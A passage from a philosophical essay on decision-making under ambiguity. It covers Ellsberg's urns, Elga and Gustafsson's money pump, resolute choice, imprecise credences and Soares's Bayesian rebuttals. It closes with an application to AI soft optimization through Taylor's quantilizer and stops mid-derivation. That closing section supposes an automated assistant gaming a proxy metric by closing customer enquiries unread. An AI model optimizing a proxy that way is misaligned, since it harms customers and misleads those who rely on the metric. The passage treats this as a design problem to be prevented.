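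The bets remain a problem for rules that make a choice optional when the priors disagree about it. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits any act with the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the agent's set, subject to further conditions. If the set runs from 0.1 to 0.8, refusing A is best under the prior of 0.8 and refusing B is best under the prior of 0.1, so the rule can permit both refusals. Levi accepted this, and denied that an agent must use the same prior for separate decisions.

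Elga considers three ways to forbid the pair of refusals while leaving each one optional on its own. On the first, the agent's range of priors narrows whenever they act, so refusing A leaves only the priors between 0.6 and 0.8. But then someone who puts on a raincoat must become confident that it will rain. On the second, an agent who refuses A plans to accept B. On the third, the series is irrational although each refusal is permissible. Elga objects to the last two with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She might be offered B after refusing A, or without ever having heard of A. B pays the same either way, and her beliefs about the rain are the same, so he concludes that refusing B cannot be irrational in one case and permissible in the other.

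### From ambiguity aversion to a preference reversal

Paying to avoid news is a bigger problem for the maxmin agent than Elga's two bets. Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (January 2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*) builds a general argument on this behaviour. Earlier results each covered only some ambiguity-averse agents. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples of dominated choices involve naive agents, and Epstein and Le Breton's theorem needs most of Savage's axioms, including the axiom that the stakes don't affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Elga and Gustafsson assume much less, so that their argument will also cover theories nobody has thought of yet.

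They describe the agent by preferences alone, without saying anything about sets of priors. Let H be a proposition about which the agent has less ambiguous evidence and U one about which the evidence is more ambiguous. A bet on a proposition gives the better of two prizes if it is true and the worse one if it is false, and a bet against it does the opposite. The agent satisfies two conditions for some pair of prizes:

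1. They prefer the bet on H to the bet on U.
2. They prefer the bet against H to the bet against U.

For the three-colour urn, let H be "the ball is red" and U be "the ball is black". The bet against red is black-or-yellow and the bet against black is red-or-yellow, so the two conditions are exactly the common choices. If H is the more ambiguous proposition, the same conditions describe someone who seeks ambiguity, and the proof applies to them too. Elga and Gustafsson claim only that if any interesting kind of sensitivity to ambiguity is rational, then preferences like these are rational as well. They do not claim that the conditions capture every kind.

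The argument also assumes that the agent can rank all acts consistently before and after learning something, that its tastes stay the same, and that it knows all this. The last assumption is Learning Elimination: if two acts have the same outcome in every state that the evidence leaves open, we can substitute one for the other without changing any ranking. The sure-thing principle is about preferences before any evidence arrives, so a person can reject it and still accept Learning Elimination, as a maxmin bettor who updates prior by prior does. An argument that relied on the sure-thing principle would not persuade people who think Ellsberg's urns refute it.

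The proof uses the proposition S, that H and U have the same truth value. At the urn, S is true exactly when the ball is yellow, since no ball is both red and black. If S is true, the bets on H and on U pay the same, and so do the bets against them. If S is false, exactly one of H and U is true, so the bet on H pays the same as the bet against U, and the bet on U pays the same as the bet against H.

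The agent cannot treat either the states where S is true or the states where S is false as negligible. If they ignored the states where S is true, they would rank the bet on H equal to the bet against U and the bet on U equal to the bet against H, so condition 1 would contradict condition 2. If they ignored the states where S is false, they would rank the bet against H equal to the bet against U, which also contradicts condition 2.

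Now suppose the agent learns that S is false. Because they can rank any two acts, they either prefer the bet against H to the bet against U or rank the bet against U at least as high.

- Suppose they prefer the bet against H. With S false, that bet pays what the bet on U pays, and the bet against U pays what the bet on H pays. By Learning Elimination, they therefore prefer the bet on U to the bet on H. If they learn instead that S is true, the bets on U and H tie. So they will rank the bet on U at least as high as the bet on H whatever they learn, although by condition 1 they now prefer the bet on H.
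- Suppose they rank the bet against U at least as high as the bet against H. If they learn instead that S is true, those two bets tie. So they will rank the bet against U at least as high whatever they learn, although by condition 2 they now prefer the bet against H.

Both possibilities are preference reversals. In the urn example, a maxmin bettor who updates prior by prior switches from black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, while one who updates by maximum likelihood switches from red to black. The proof shows that no other way of updating avoids both reversals if it respects Learning Elimination and still ranks every pair of acts.

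A medical example from the same paper shows how ordinary the news can be. A patient can have a well-studied procedure that works half the time or one of two untried procedures, and the patient knows that exactly one of the untried ones would work. The ambiguity-averse patient prefers the well-studied procedure to either. Suppose a free test can reveal whether the well-studied procedure and the first untried one would have the same result. Let r be the unknown chance that the untried one works, and suppose the two results are independent. If the test says "same", the chance that the well-studied procedure works is

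(½ × r) / (½ × r + ½ × (1 − r)) = r,

and if it says "different", the chance is 1 − r. Either answer replaces a known chance of one half with an unknown one. A maxmin patient who thinks r could be anything from 0 to 1 will then rate all three procedures equally, at the value of certain failure.

### From a preference reversal to a money pump

Elga and Gustafsson use *soured* acts to turn a reversal into a loss. A soured act is the original act with a small certain penalty added, such as $1. They assume that people prefer an act to its soured version, and that if someone prefers X to Y, some penalty is small enough that they still prefer the soured X to Y.

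The table gives the payoffs of three bets on the three-colour urn. It also shows how a maxmin bettor who allows for every composition of the urn rates each bet before and after hearing whether the ball is yellow.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Rating before the news | Rating if yellow | Rating if not yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-or-yellow less $1 | −$1 | $99 | $99 | 65.7 | 99 | −1 |
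| Black-or-yellow less $2 | −$2 | $98 | $98 | 64.7 | 98 | −2 |
| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |

The bettor starts with black-or-yellow less $1 and faces the following decisions:

1. They can pay another $1. If they do, they keep black-or-yellow less $2, hear nothing about the ball and make no more choices.
2. If they do not pay, they hear whether the ball is yellow.
3. They can then keep black-or-yellow less $1 or exchange it for red-or-yellow at no charge.

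A sophisticated bettor reasons backward from the final choice. If the ball is yellow, they will exchange, because $100 is better than $99. If it is not yellow, they will also exchange, because they rate exchanging at 33.3 and not exchanging at −1. Declining to pay would therefore leave them with red-or-yellow, which they now rate at 33.3, so they pay and keep a bet they rate at 64.7. But declining both to pay and to exchange would have left them with black-or-yellow less $1, which is a dollar better than what they get by paying, whatever the colour of the ball.

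The bettor starts a dollar short because the original black-or-yellow bet pays the same as the red-or-yellow bet when the ball is yellow. The missing dollar breaks this tie, so the argument needs no assumption about what people do when they are indifferent.

Reasoning from the end of a series of choices is known as *backward induction*. A well-known difficulty is that it usually assumes an agent would choose rationally even at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally, which the game theorist Ken Binmore argued is doubtful. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this difficulty by assuming only that the agent chooses rationally at points they can reach without irrational choices. Suppose that declining to pay were rational. Then the bettor could reach the later choices without an irrational choice, would choose rationally there, and would end up with red-or-yellow. But they prefer paying to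 that outcome, so declining is not rational.

It is less clear that the bettor could have kept the better bet for free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein said that sophisticated choice avoids the problem of choosing dominated acts. On that view, the bettor cannot keep black-or-yellow less $1 when deciding whether to pay, and the extra dollar protects them from an exchange that they now regard as bad. But nothing outside the bettor forces the exchange. They can refuse every offer in the series, and they pay only because they expect that they won't want to refuse the last one. The bettor is therefore paying for relief from a conflict between their own preferences, and Elga and Gustafsson seem right to call this a loss.

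A naive bettor keeps the dollar in this series of trades but loses one in another, as in the earlier choice of tickets. Suppose the bettor starts with red-or-yellow plus $1 and can exchange it for black-or-yellow less $1. The bettor will then hear whether the ball is yellow and can exchange the new bet for plain red-or-yellow. The naive bettor makes both exchanges and ends up with red-or-yellow without the extra dollar. So does a *myopic* bettor, who treats each trade as if it were the last. The sophisticated bettor foresees this and keeps the extra dollar, so anyone trying to pump a particular agent would first have to know how that agent plans.

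Elga and Gustafsson mention two limits to the result. The proof does not cover someone who uses ambiguity only to break exact ties, so that any penalty, however small, would outweigh it. That person's choices match those of some Bayesian anyway. The proof also requires a strict preference in both conditions. An agent who ranks the bets on H and U equally and prefers the bet against H can still be pumped, but only if we also assume that making an act worse in some states the agent does not ignore always makes it worse overall. The maxmin bettor in the table violates that assumption. They rate red-or-yellow at 33.3 because the urn may contain no yellow balls, and would give it the same rating if the prize for yellow were $99.

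### Ways to resist the pump

The paper is so recent that most replies come from people who had already rejected one of its premises. Levi and the economist Truman Bewley rejected completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no ranking of the two bets after learning that S is false, in which case neither half of the proof applies.

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, had already recommended this escape. He argued that agents who keep a complete ranking but drop the independence axiom can make a series of choices that leaves them with something they initially rated below what they could have guaranteed. Levi's theory, which drops the complete ranking, avoids this. The *Editors' Note* to the discussion of his article introduces two critics, Edward McClennen, who thought independence was the axiom to give up, and Peter Hammond,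 who opposed any weakening of expected utility. Unlike Elga and Gustafsson's argument, Seidenfeld's requires lotteries with known odds and the stronger kind of backward induction.

But agents with incomplete preferences also face money pumps, which Gustafsson has described in separate work, and Levi's rule can let them refuse both of Elga's bets and so miss a sure gain. Seidenfeld did not think such refusals were irrational. He repeated a saying he had heard attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who will take neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2, and added that he was sure cowards may be rational. If missing a sure gain is less serious than paying for nothing, giving up completeness has an advantage over giving up independence.

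Elga and Gustafsson assume that the same ranking of acts applies to every menu, but an agent's preferences might depend on which options are available. Nehring's robust choice depends on the menu, as does regret minimization, which Halpern and Leung (2015) apply to choices over time in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. The regret of an act in a state is the difference between what the act yields there and the most that any option on the menu would have yielded. The agent calculates each act's expected regret under every prior and picks the act whose highest expected regret is lowest.

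Halpern and Leung prove that, when no new information arrives, regret minimizers do not reverse their plans if options they have already passed up still count as part of the menu. If those options drop out, a student may put off studying until tomorrow and then put it off again. When new information does arrive, preventing reversals requires both counting the lost options and having priors that satisfy a condition similar to rectangularity. Minimizing regret does not, however, lead to both of Ellsberg's common choices. If the menu is red or black, betting on red causes a regret of 100 when the ball is black, so its expected regret can reach 66.7, while the expected regret of betting on black is always 33.3. A regret minimizer who allows for every composition of the urn therefore bets on black.

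Hanany and Klibanoff keep the common choices and reject Learning Elimination. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a LessWrong post, does the same in a simpler way, using Raiffa's coin. Suppose the bettor puts the chances of black and of yellow each between 2/9 and 4/9, and a coin decides which of the two colours a $9 bet is on. Before the toss, the bet is worth exactly $3. If the coin lands heads, the bettor holds a $9 bet on black, which a maxmin agent values at $2, while a fresh toss would again be worth $3. A naive bettor would therefore pay 50 cents to toss again, then another 50 cents after that, and so on.

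The post proposes that the bettor keep track of how the original bet hedged the two colours, so that after heads the bet on black keeps its value of 3 and another toss has no appeal. The post compares this to the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, who tosses a coin to decide who gets it. She does not toss again once a child has won, because both children had a fair chance. The comparison explains why it can make sense to care about what might have happened. But the mother cares about fairness itself, while the bettor cares only about money, so it is harder to see why a payoff that can no longer occur should matter to the bettor.

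### Resolute choice

Philosophers including McClennen, David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have defended resolute choice as an answer to arguments of this kind. The resolute bettor declines to pay the extra dollar, hears the news, and keeps black-or-yellow less $1 even if the ball is not yellow. They also avoid a loss in the series designed for naive bettors, because they make the first exchange and refuse the second. The resolute bettor may prefer red after the news and still stick to black, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff's bettor changes their beliefs so as to go on preferring black.

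The argument for being resolute is that people who keep to their plans do better by their own standards. Before the news, the bettor rates the resolute plan at 65.7, paying at 64.7 and giving in at 33.3, so they have good reason to want to be resolute. But after hearing "not yellow", they hold a bet they rate at −1 and could exchange it for one they rate at 33.3.

Elga's case of Sally targets this step. He argues that if Sally does not mind breaking plans, having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He endorses an objection by Michael Bratman, who adapted J. J. C. Smart's complaint that rule utilitarians worship rules because they follow a useful rule even where breaking it would do more good. McClennen and Laura DeHelian replied to Bratman. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson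 maintains that the trouble with resolute choice becomes apparent once its defenders spell it out in detail.

Resolute choice answers the charge of exploitability, since the resolute bettor never ends up with a bet that is worse in every state than one they could have kept. But it leaves open why the bettor should act on a preference they no longer have. A plan might itself be a reason to act, as a promise is, but this has to be true of plans in general and not assumed only to protect ambiguity aversion. People who think promises to oneself are binding will find resolute choice natural, and others will side with Elga.

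### Whether being exploitable is irrational

The classic money pump exploits circular preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers and economists have disputed both steps of the argument, from circular preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. Elga and Gustafsson conclude that if it is irrational to be open to a money pump, then it is irrational to be sensitive to ambiguity.

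In a footnote they mention two things that would still be needed, citing the philosopher Alan Hájek for both. One is a converse result showing that suitable agents who are not sensitive to ambiguity escape money pumps. If every agent were open to some pump, being open to one would not count against any agent. Bayesians escape this pump. The expected utility of an act is the average of its expected utilities given S and given not-S, weighted by the probabilities of S and not-S. If Y is at least as good as X in both cases, it is at least as good on average, so a Bayesian never has a preference reversal. A more general worry is that even expected-utility maximizers lose money in some infinite series of trades, but Gustafsson argues that they avoid this if they use foresight.

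The money-pump argument also needs an answer to the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. One obvious objection is that the pump requires an unusual arrangement. Somebody has to offer the bettor a way to avoid one particular piece of news, at a suitable price, and then offer a free exchange if the bettor declines. An agent who will never meet such offers loses nothing by being vulnerable to them, and might reasonably accept a small risk of losing a dollar in return for choices they find more sensible. Defenders of money pumps can reply that the loss only reveals a conflict in the agent's preferences, which exists whether or not anybody exploits it. But if the conflict is what makes the agent irrational, the lost dollar adds little to the case, and the argument depends on whether people can rationally change their ranking of bets when news makes one more ambiguous.

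Even without an exploiter, an ambiguity-averse agent will sometimes turn down free and relevant information, as the patient offered the test would. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) find it compelling both that no rational person would pay to avoid free evidence and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs, and they call this conflict puzzling. In a 2012 correction, Elga noted that the maxmin rule sometimes requires such payments, but said only that some people find this counterintuitive.

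## Whether a rational agent must have a single prior

The main defence of ambiguity-averse people starts from their beliefs, whereas money-pump arguments are objections to their choices. Someone with very little evidence has no grounds for one exact probability, so if rationality required one, they would have to invent it.

### Inventing a probability to satisfy the axioms

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a poster for a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". You have never heard either word. They might name enzymes, grammatical structures in an ancient language or objects in algebra. A Bayesian must assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites, and 50% looks like the neutral choice. But you could also treat four possibilities as equally likely: cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites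 are a kind of cydophine, the two never overlap, or they overlap in part. The probability is then 25%, and you have no reason to prefer one way of dividing the possibilities to the other.

A coin of unknown bias raises the same difficulty. You could give each of 1,000 tosses an independent chance of ½ of landing heads, and be practically certain of getting between 400 and 600 heads. Or you could treat every total from 0 to 1,000 heads as equally likely, which also gives each toss a chance of ½ but makes the chance of 400 to 600 heads only about 20%. Being neutral about single tosses does not determine which of these priors you should have.

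The argument against always obeying Savage goes roughly like this:

1. Savage's axioms require a person's preferences to fit together, but they do not limit which prior the person has. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless will stay certain whatever the evidence, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, and will satisfy every axiom.
2. That person is irrational, so rationality must also require beliefs to fit the data and scientific reasoning. Gilboa and colleagues call this external coherence, as opposed to the internal coherence that the axioms describe.
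3. A demanding version of external coherence says that people should hold only beliefs they can justify. With thin evidence, nobody can justify one exact prior.
4. People with thin evidence therefore cannot meet both demands in full, and giving up an axiom may be more rational than making up a prior and taking it seriously.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The later paper *Rationality of belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2012) argues more fully that the axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. Bayesians will resist step 3. They can say that someone who acts on a 50% estimate isn't claiming to know anything, and picked a number only because they had to decide.

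Gilboa and colleagues reply with cases where the choice of prior has serious consequences. A health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard schedule for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides, and "I picked a prior" seems a poor explanation to give their parents. Likewise, a government does not justify a war by assuming a 90% chance that another country is building nuclear weapons when 20% would fit the evidence equally well.

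They see two options for the official, who can keep to a default, such as current medical practice, unless there is good reason to change it, or use a cautious rule such as maxmin. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, since defaults favour the status quo and maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. But they think that following Savage's axioms is not perfectly rational here either, and that some problems have no perfectly rational answer. They compare this to morality, where we may feel that we should give money to a beggar and also treat equally poor people equally, but be unable to do both.

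Which axiom to give up depends on the case. Nobody needs to rank bets about cydophines, so we can drop completeness there. Decisions about the economy can't wait, so in that case they would accept completeness, "with a heavy sigh", and relax the sure-thing principle instead.

They also find the principle less compelling when a theorist has to construct the states. In the two-urn problem, applying it requires considering the event that the two urns yield balls of different colours, but the bettor draws from only one urn and will never learn whether this happened. Only four bets are on offer, yet Savage's theory requires a ranking of all 16 acts that assign a prize or nothing to the four pairs of colours. This also bears on the money pump for the two urns, where the news that upsets the bettor's preferences is about the same event. The defence is weaker for the three-colour urn, because "the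 ball is yellow" is part of the problem and anyone can check it.

### Choices one can defend and choices no one can refute

If evidence settles some comparisons and leaves others open, a person needs one standard for what the evidence supports and another for what to do. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives the person two rankings. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong.

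Both rankings use the same set of priors, C. The objective ranking puts f at least as high as g if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in C, as in Nehring's account. The subjective ranking follows the maxmin rule over C. The objective ranking therefore satisfies independence but leaves some pairs of acts unranked. At the three-colour urn, nobody can prove that betting on red is better than betting on black, since there may be more than 30 black balls. The subjective ranking is complete but does not satisfy independence, because someone who ranks black and yellow equally for lack of information need not be embarrassed to prefer a hedge between them.

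Two conditions connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires the person to adopt any preference that others could prove correct. *Caution* requires the person to rank a lottery with known odds at least as high as an uncertain act, unless they can prove that the act is at least as good. Given the more standard axioms, these conditions hold exactly when the person follows the maxmin rule over the set of priors that defines what they can prove.

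This gives maxmin a new rationale, as a way to complete a ranking that the evidence leaves incomplete. But the result depends mostly on Caution, a strong requirement that produces the extreme choices that make the maxmin rule seem too cautious. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding than Consistency and discuss dropping it. Without it, the person may apply the maxmin rule to a smaller set than C. If they also keep independence, that set shrinks to a single prior from C, and the person is a Bayesian.

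So the two-level account allows that an ambiguity-averse person can be rational without showing the Bayesian to be irrational. Both can defend the same comparisons to everyone else, but they differ in how they settle the remaining ones. On this account, whether the maxmin person's choices can be refuted depends on whether people who choose that way would change their minds when shown the money pump, and nobody seems to have tested this.

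### Credences as wide as the evidence

The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes as an opponent, grants that people cannot form perfectly sharp credences, or degrees of belief, but he also thinks that they should not always try. Imprecise credences, he writes, are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On his view, a person's belief should be the whole family of credence functions that the evidence does not exclude. For Ellsberg's known urn, every function in the family assigns red ½. For the unknown urn, the credences in red range from 0 to 1. A single credence would be ½ in both cases and would not record the difference in what Keynes called weight.

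Bayesians can also record the difference with a prior over the possible compositions of an urn, which can be narrow or wide even when its average is ½. The dispute is then about whether the width should matter to a single bet. Joyce's view is also hard to reconcile with his claim that credences are rational because they are close to the truth. One measure of closeness gives a person with credence x in rain a penalty of (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is p expects the smallest penalty by setting x = p, so they expect to do best by keeping the credence they have. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that Joyce cannot keep both views, because a theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane shows that no measure with this property exists for imprecise credences.

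A better-known objection is *dilation*, in which learning something widens a range of credences. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a coin. Suppose you have no evidence about a claim, such as that all cydophines are abordites. A friend who knows whether it is true takes a fair coin and writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. The friend paints over the heads and tails designs so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses the coin. It lands with "true" facing up.

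Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly ½, and your credence in the claim ranged from 0 to 1. "True" faces up if the claim is true and the coin landed heads, or if the claim is false and the coin landed tails, so the arithmetic is the same as for the patient's test. If a prior in your set assigns the claim probability r, it assigns heads probability r after you see "true" and 1 − r after you see "false".

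Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads spreads from ½ to the whole range whichever word you see. White finds this absurd, because you knew the coin was fair and knew in advance that you would end up with no opinion on whether it landed heads. He thinks your credence in heads should stay at ½, and that your credence in the claim should therefore have been ½ all along.

Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that seeing "true" is evidence about heads, and that its strength depends entirely on how likely the claim is, which you do not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* also warns that a range leaves out information that the set of priors contains. A prior that gives the claim 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after "true" and 0.1 after "false", and these average to the original ½. The two results leave you with the same range but different beliefs,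 because each prior moves one way after "true" and the other way after "false". This answers the charge that you have forgotten the coin was fair. It doesn't help a maxmin agent with a $100 bet on heads, whose rating of the bet falls from 50 to 0 after either result and who would pay not to look at the coin.

### Who chooses the set

Sets of priors can also fail to respond to evidence at all, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Suppose we follow Joyce's advice literally and include every prior about a coin of unknown bias, and the coin then lands heads 100 times in a row. Some priors in the set put so much weight on a bias towards tails that 100 heads barely change the probability they give to heads on the next toss. However many heads we observe, the set contains priors extreme enough to keep the range of probabilities for heads at 0 to 1. To learn anything, the agent must leave out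 these extreme priors even though no evidence has yet excluded them.

So somebody has to choose the set, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the health official expects between 10 and 50 deaths a year without the vaccine and between 5 and 60 with it. Under the maxmin rule the official leaves the vaccine out, because 60 is worse than 50. A colleague using the same rule who puts the upper figure with the vaccine at 45 will include it. A maxmin rating depends only on the edge of the set, where the evidence is usually weakest. In the two-ranking paper, Gilboa and colleagues accept that what counts as hard evidence is "ultimately a subjective matter", like the choice of significance level in a statistical test.

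The defender has an answer when one action is best for every reasonable way of drawing the boundary. The boundary's vagueness then does no harm, and the person has avoided using a made-up number. When the choice depends on where the boundary is drawn, the maxmin official also relies on a made-up number, which will be no easier to explain to the parents.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to calling Hanany and Klibanoff's updated set a belief, and they make the same complaint about the whole ambiguity literature, whose "beliefs" they say have little to do with the concept that economists and game theorists use. Gilboa and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that the set in the original maxmin theorem is derived from preferences and need not match any set of probabilities that the person has in mind. But Savage also derived his prior from preferences, so a Bayesian who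 relies on his theorem alone is in the same position. Tying the set to what a person could prove to others at least gives it a meaning apart from their choices.

### Perry and Caul

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, defended the Bayesian side in a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong. The last post is *Knightian uncertainty* (another name for ambiguity). An acquaintance who followed the maxmin rule had told Soares that no Bayesian could have the acquaintance's preferences. In his example, which works like Elga's two bets, a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A maxmin agent refuses a ticket on heads alone or on tails alone but buys the pair for a sure gain.

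Soares replied with two imaginary Bayesians who make the same choices:

- Paranoid Perry believes that nature picks the coin's bias after he has picked his bet, and always picks the worst one for him.
- Cautious Caul believes that every bias is real in some part of the world, with a version of himself in each part, and he cares only about the version that faces the worst odds.

Soares's Perry and Caul both choose as a maxmin agent would while maximizing expected utility, so a maxmin agent's choices don't by themselves prove that it isn't Bayesian. But Soares gets this result by changing the problem. In Savage's theory, an act doesn't change which state is true, and a consequence is worth the same whichever act led to it. Perry rejects the first assumption and Caul rejects the second. If we can drop these assumptions freely, we can describe almost any pattern of choices as maximizing expected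 utility, so the description tells us little.

Perry and Caul are more useful as a challenge to the maxmin rule. Soares thinks that anyone who follows the rule must, like them, be treating their own lack of knowledge as a feature of the world, and that nobody sensible would want to share either one's outlook. A maxmin agent can reply that focusing on the worst case is only a way of being careful when the odds are unknown, and does not require believing in a hostile opponent. The agent then has to explain why this kind of care is a good idea when nobody is working against them.

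Soares argues that it is not even care in the ordinary sense. In his Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B:

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,300 (average $3) | win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,500 (average $5) | win $10 |

If utility is just money, drawer A has a maxmin rating of 3 and drawer B has a rating of 2, so the maxmin agent opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000. It guards against facing the wrong box but otherwise gambles recklessly. Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. A person who dreads losing $1,000 should give that loss a very low utility, and will then open drawer B. This is right, but a maxmin agent can use the same utilities and open drawer B too, so the example shows only that ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion.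 No change in the utilities can account for the common choices at Ellsberg's urns, so Soares has to say those choices are mistaken.

Another of his examples is more troubling. Two tennis players have finished a match, and you have a logical formula that is true exactly when Anabel won, but you have not yet worked out whether it is true. Your credence that she won ought to be 0 or 1, and you don't know which. If you treat this as ambiguity, you will refuse odds of a billion to one on the player of your choice, because for either player, one of the credences you are considering is 0. You can avoid this by letting Raiffa's coin choose the player, but only if you can stick to the plan once the coin has landed.

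When evidence is thin, Soares recommends wider error bars, a readiness to change one's mind and a search for more information, and he thinks a Bayesian can do all of this. He argues that one still has to act on a best guess, because doing nothing is also a choice. Defenders of imprecise credences agree that everyone must choose, but they deny that the choice reveals a belief. A person forced at gunpoint to name a probability will name one, and that does not show they believed it beforehand.

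### How sets of priors do in practice

If arguments about justification end in a draw, one might ask which agents make better decisions. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) simulated bets on a coin of unknown bias, whose chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In each round, a player saw four new tosses and was offered a ticket that paid 1 if the next toss was heads. The player could buy or sell the ticket at a random price between 0 and 1, or do neither. Each test lasted 1,000 rounds, and players remembered all earlier tosses.

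The Bayesian player, Stan, starts with a flat prior over the coin's bias. His rival has a set of priors, whose expected chances of heads range from 1% to 99%, and updates each by Bayes' rule. The rival values a bet at ¾ of its highest expected payoff plus ¼ of its lowest. This rule had done best in earlier simulations among the rules for sets of priors.

Stan did as well as his rival when the coin was not strongly biased and better when it was. Suppose, for example, that in one round the chance of heads is 0.9, eight of the first nine tosses were heads, and the ticket costs 0.7. Stan puts the chance of heads at 9/11, or 0.82, so he buys and gains 0.2 on average. His rival's range still runs from 0.08 to 0.98. The rival rates buying at 0.06 and selling at 0.39, and so sells, losing 0.2 on average. A narrower set of priors would have done better, but using one would have meant assuming knowledge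 that the player did not have. Peden and colleagues call this the Ambiguity Dilemma.

They also tried a rule called Alpha Cut, which discards any prior that made the evidence much less likely than the best prior did. It avoids inertia but did no better in the simulation, and the range of credences can stay wide despite strong evidence. With a threshold of 0.75, a player who has seen 200 heads in a row still has credences ranging from 0.75 to 1, whereas Stan's credence is above 0.99.

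The result counts against the claim that people should always include every prior the evidence allows. It is weaker evidence against ambiguity aversion, because a player who gives the best case three times the weight of the worst is seeking ambiguity. In the round above, a maxmin player would neither buy nor sell, and so would gain and lose nothing. The coin's five biases were also evenly spread, which suits a flat prior, and the players had thousands of tosses to learn from. The health official has no such series of repeated trials and no agreed list of possible hypotheses.

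### Ideal and limited reasoners

Soares allows that maxmin can be a good rule of thumb for people. They are overconfident, and when asked to imagine the worst case they tend to think of something fairly mild. Most of their payoffs come as money, time or friendship, and they rarely know what these are worth in utility. Those who offer them bets usually have a motive. He thinks that if we could correct people's biases and calculate their utilities, maximizing expected utility would be the only sane rule.

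On this view, an ideal reasoner has a single prior over everything and no aversion to ambiguity, while a limited reasoner often does well to keep a range of probabilities and be wary of unknown odds, especially where somebody else may have designed the situation. If I think an event has a 10% to 20% chance, and I would act the same way on any figure in that range, looking for a more exact one would waste effort. If the exact figure would change what I do, I can ask whether working it out is worth the time.

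Limited reasoners should not always copy the features they know an ideal reasoner would have. In a standard economic model of income tax, the best schedule has a marginal rate of zero on the highest income. A government that knows this but cannot calculate the rest of the schedule may do more harm by guessing where to put the zero rate than by leaving it out. Similarly, a person who knows that an ideal reasoner would have a single prior may still choose worse by making one up than by being cautious.

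This explains why ambiguity aversion is common and often sensible, and it lets the Bayesian keep expected utility as the ideal. But it treats the problem as a lack of computing power, whereas the thin-evidence defence was about a lack of evidence. An agent who knows only that 60 of the balls are black or yellow cannot work out how many are black, even with unlimited computing power. If any prior is rationally permissible, the ideal agent's prior for the urn is as arbitrary as anyone else's, and Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's complaint still applies. If only one is permissible, Bayesians still have to say which one and why.

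## Soft optimization as worst-case choice over possible objectives

The bettor's problem at the urn and the soft optimizer's problem have the same form if we treat the true objective as the unknown state. In the shop with the automated assistant, one possible true objective agrees with the count of closed enquiries everywhere. Another agrees with the count except that closing an enquiry unread is a disaster. The assistant chooses among *policies*, where a policy π assigns probability π(a) to each action a. A policy's value under a possible objective is the average value of its actions, weighted by their probabilities, just as a bet had an expected utility under each composition of the urn. The maxmin rule then picks the policy with the highest minimum value across the objectives that might be true.

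Savage's theory assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state, but here the state determines what each prize is worth. We can restore the assumption by describing each consequence as an amount of true value, but then the possible objectives must share a unit. If one of them used a unit a tenth the size, its values would be ten times as large, and it could set the minimum for that reason alone. In the results below, we fix the unit by writing the true objective as the proxy score minus a hidden cost.

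### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI, the AI safety research institute where she worked, announced in November 2015. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by their proxy score U(a) and takes the best ones until their probabilities γ(a) under the base distribution add up to q. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts. The agent then picks among these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each. With q = 1 it samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it always takes the highest-scoring action with positive base probability.

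A q-quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the shop's staff close one enquiry in a thousand unread, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour will close at most one in a hundred unread.

Now suppose that the true value of an action is U(a) − c(a), where the hidden cost c(a) is zero or positive. Nobody knows the hidden costs of particular actions, but the designers trust the base distribution enough to say that its average hidden cost, Σ γ(a) × c(a), is at most k. Taylor's result is that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee under these conditions:

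1. The expected hidden cost of a policy is Σ π(a) × c(a), which is the same as Σ [π(a)/γ(a)] × γ(a) × c(a).
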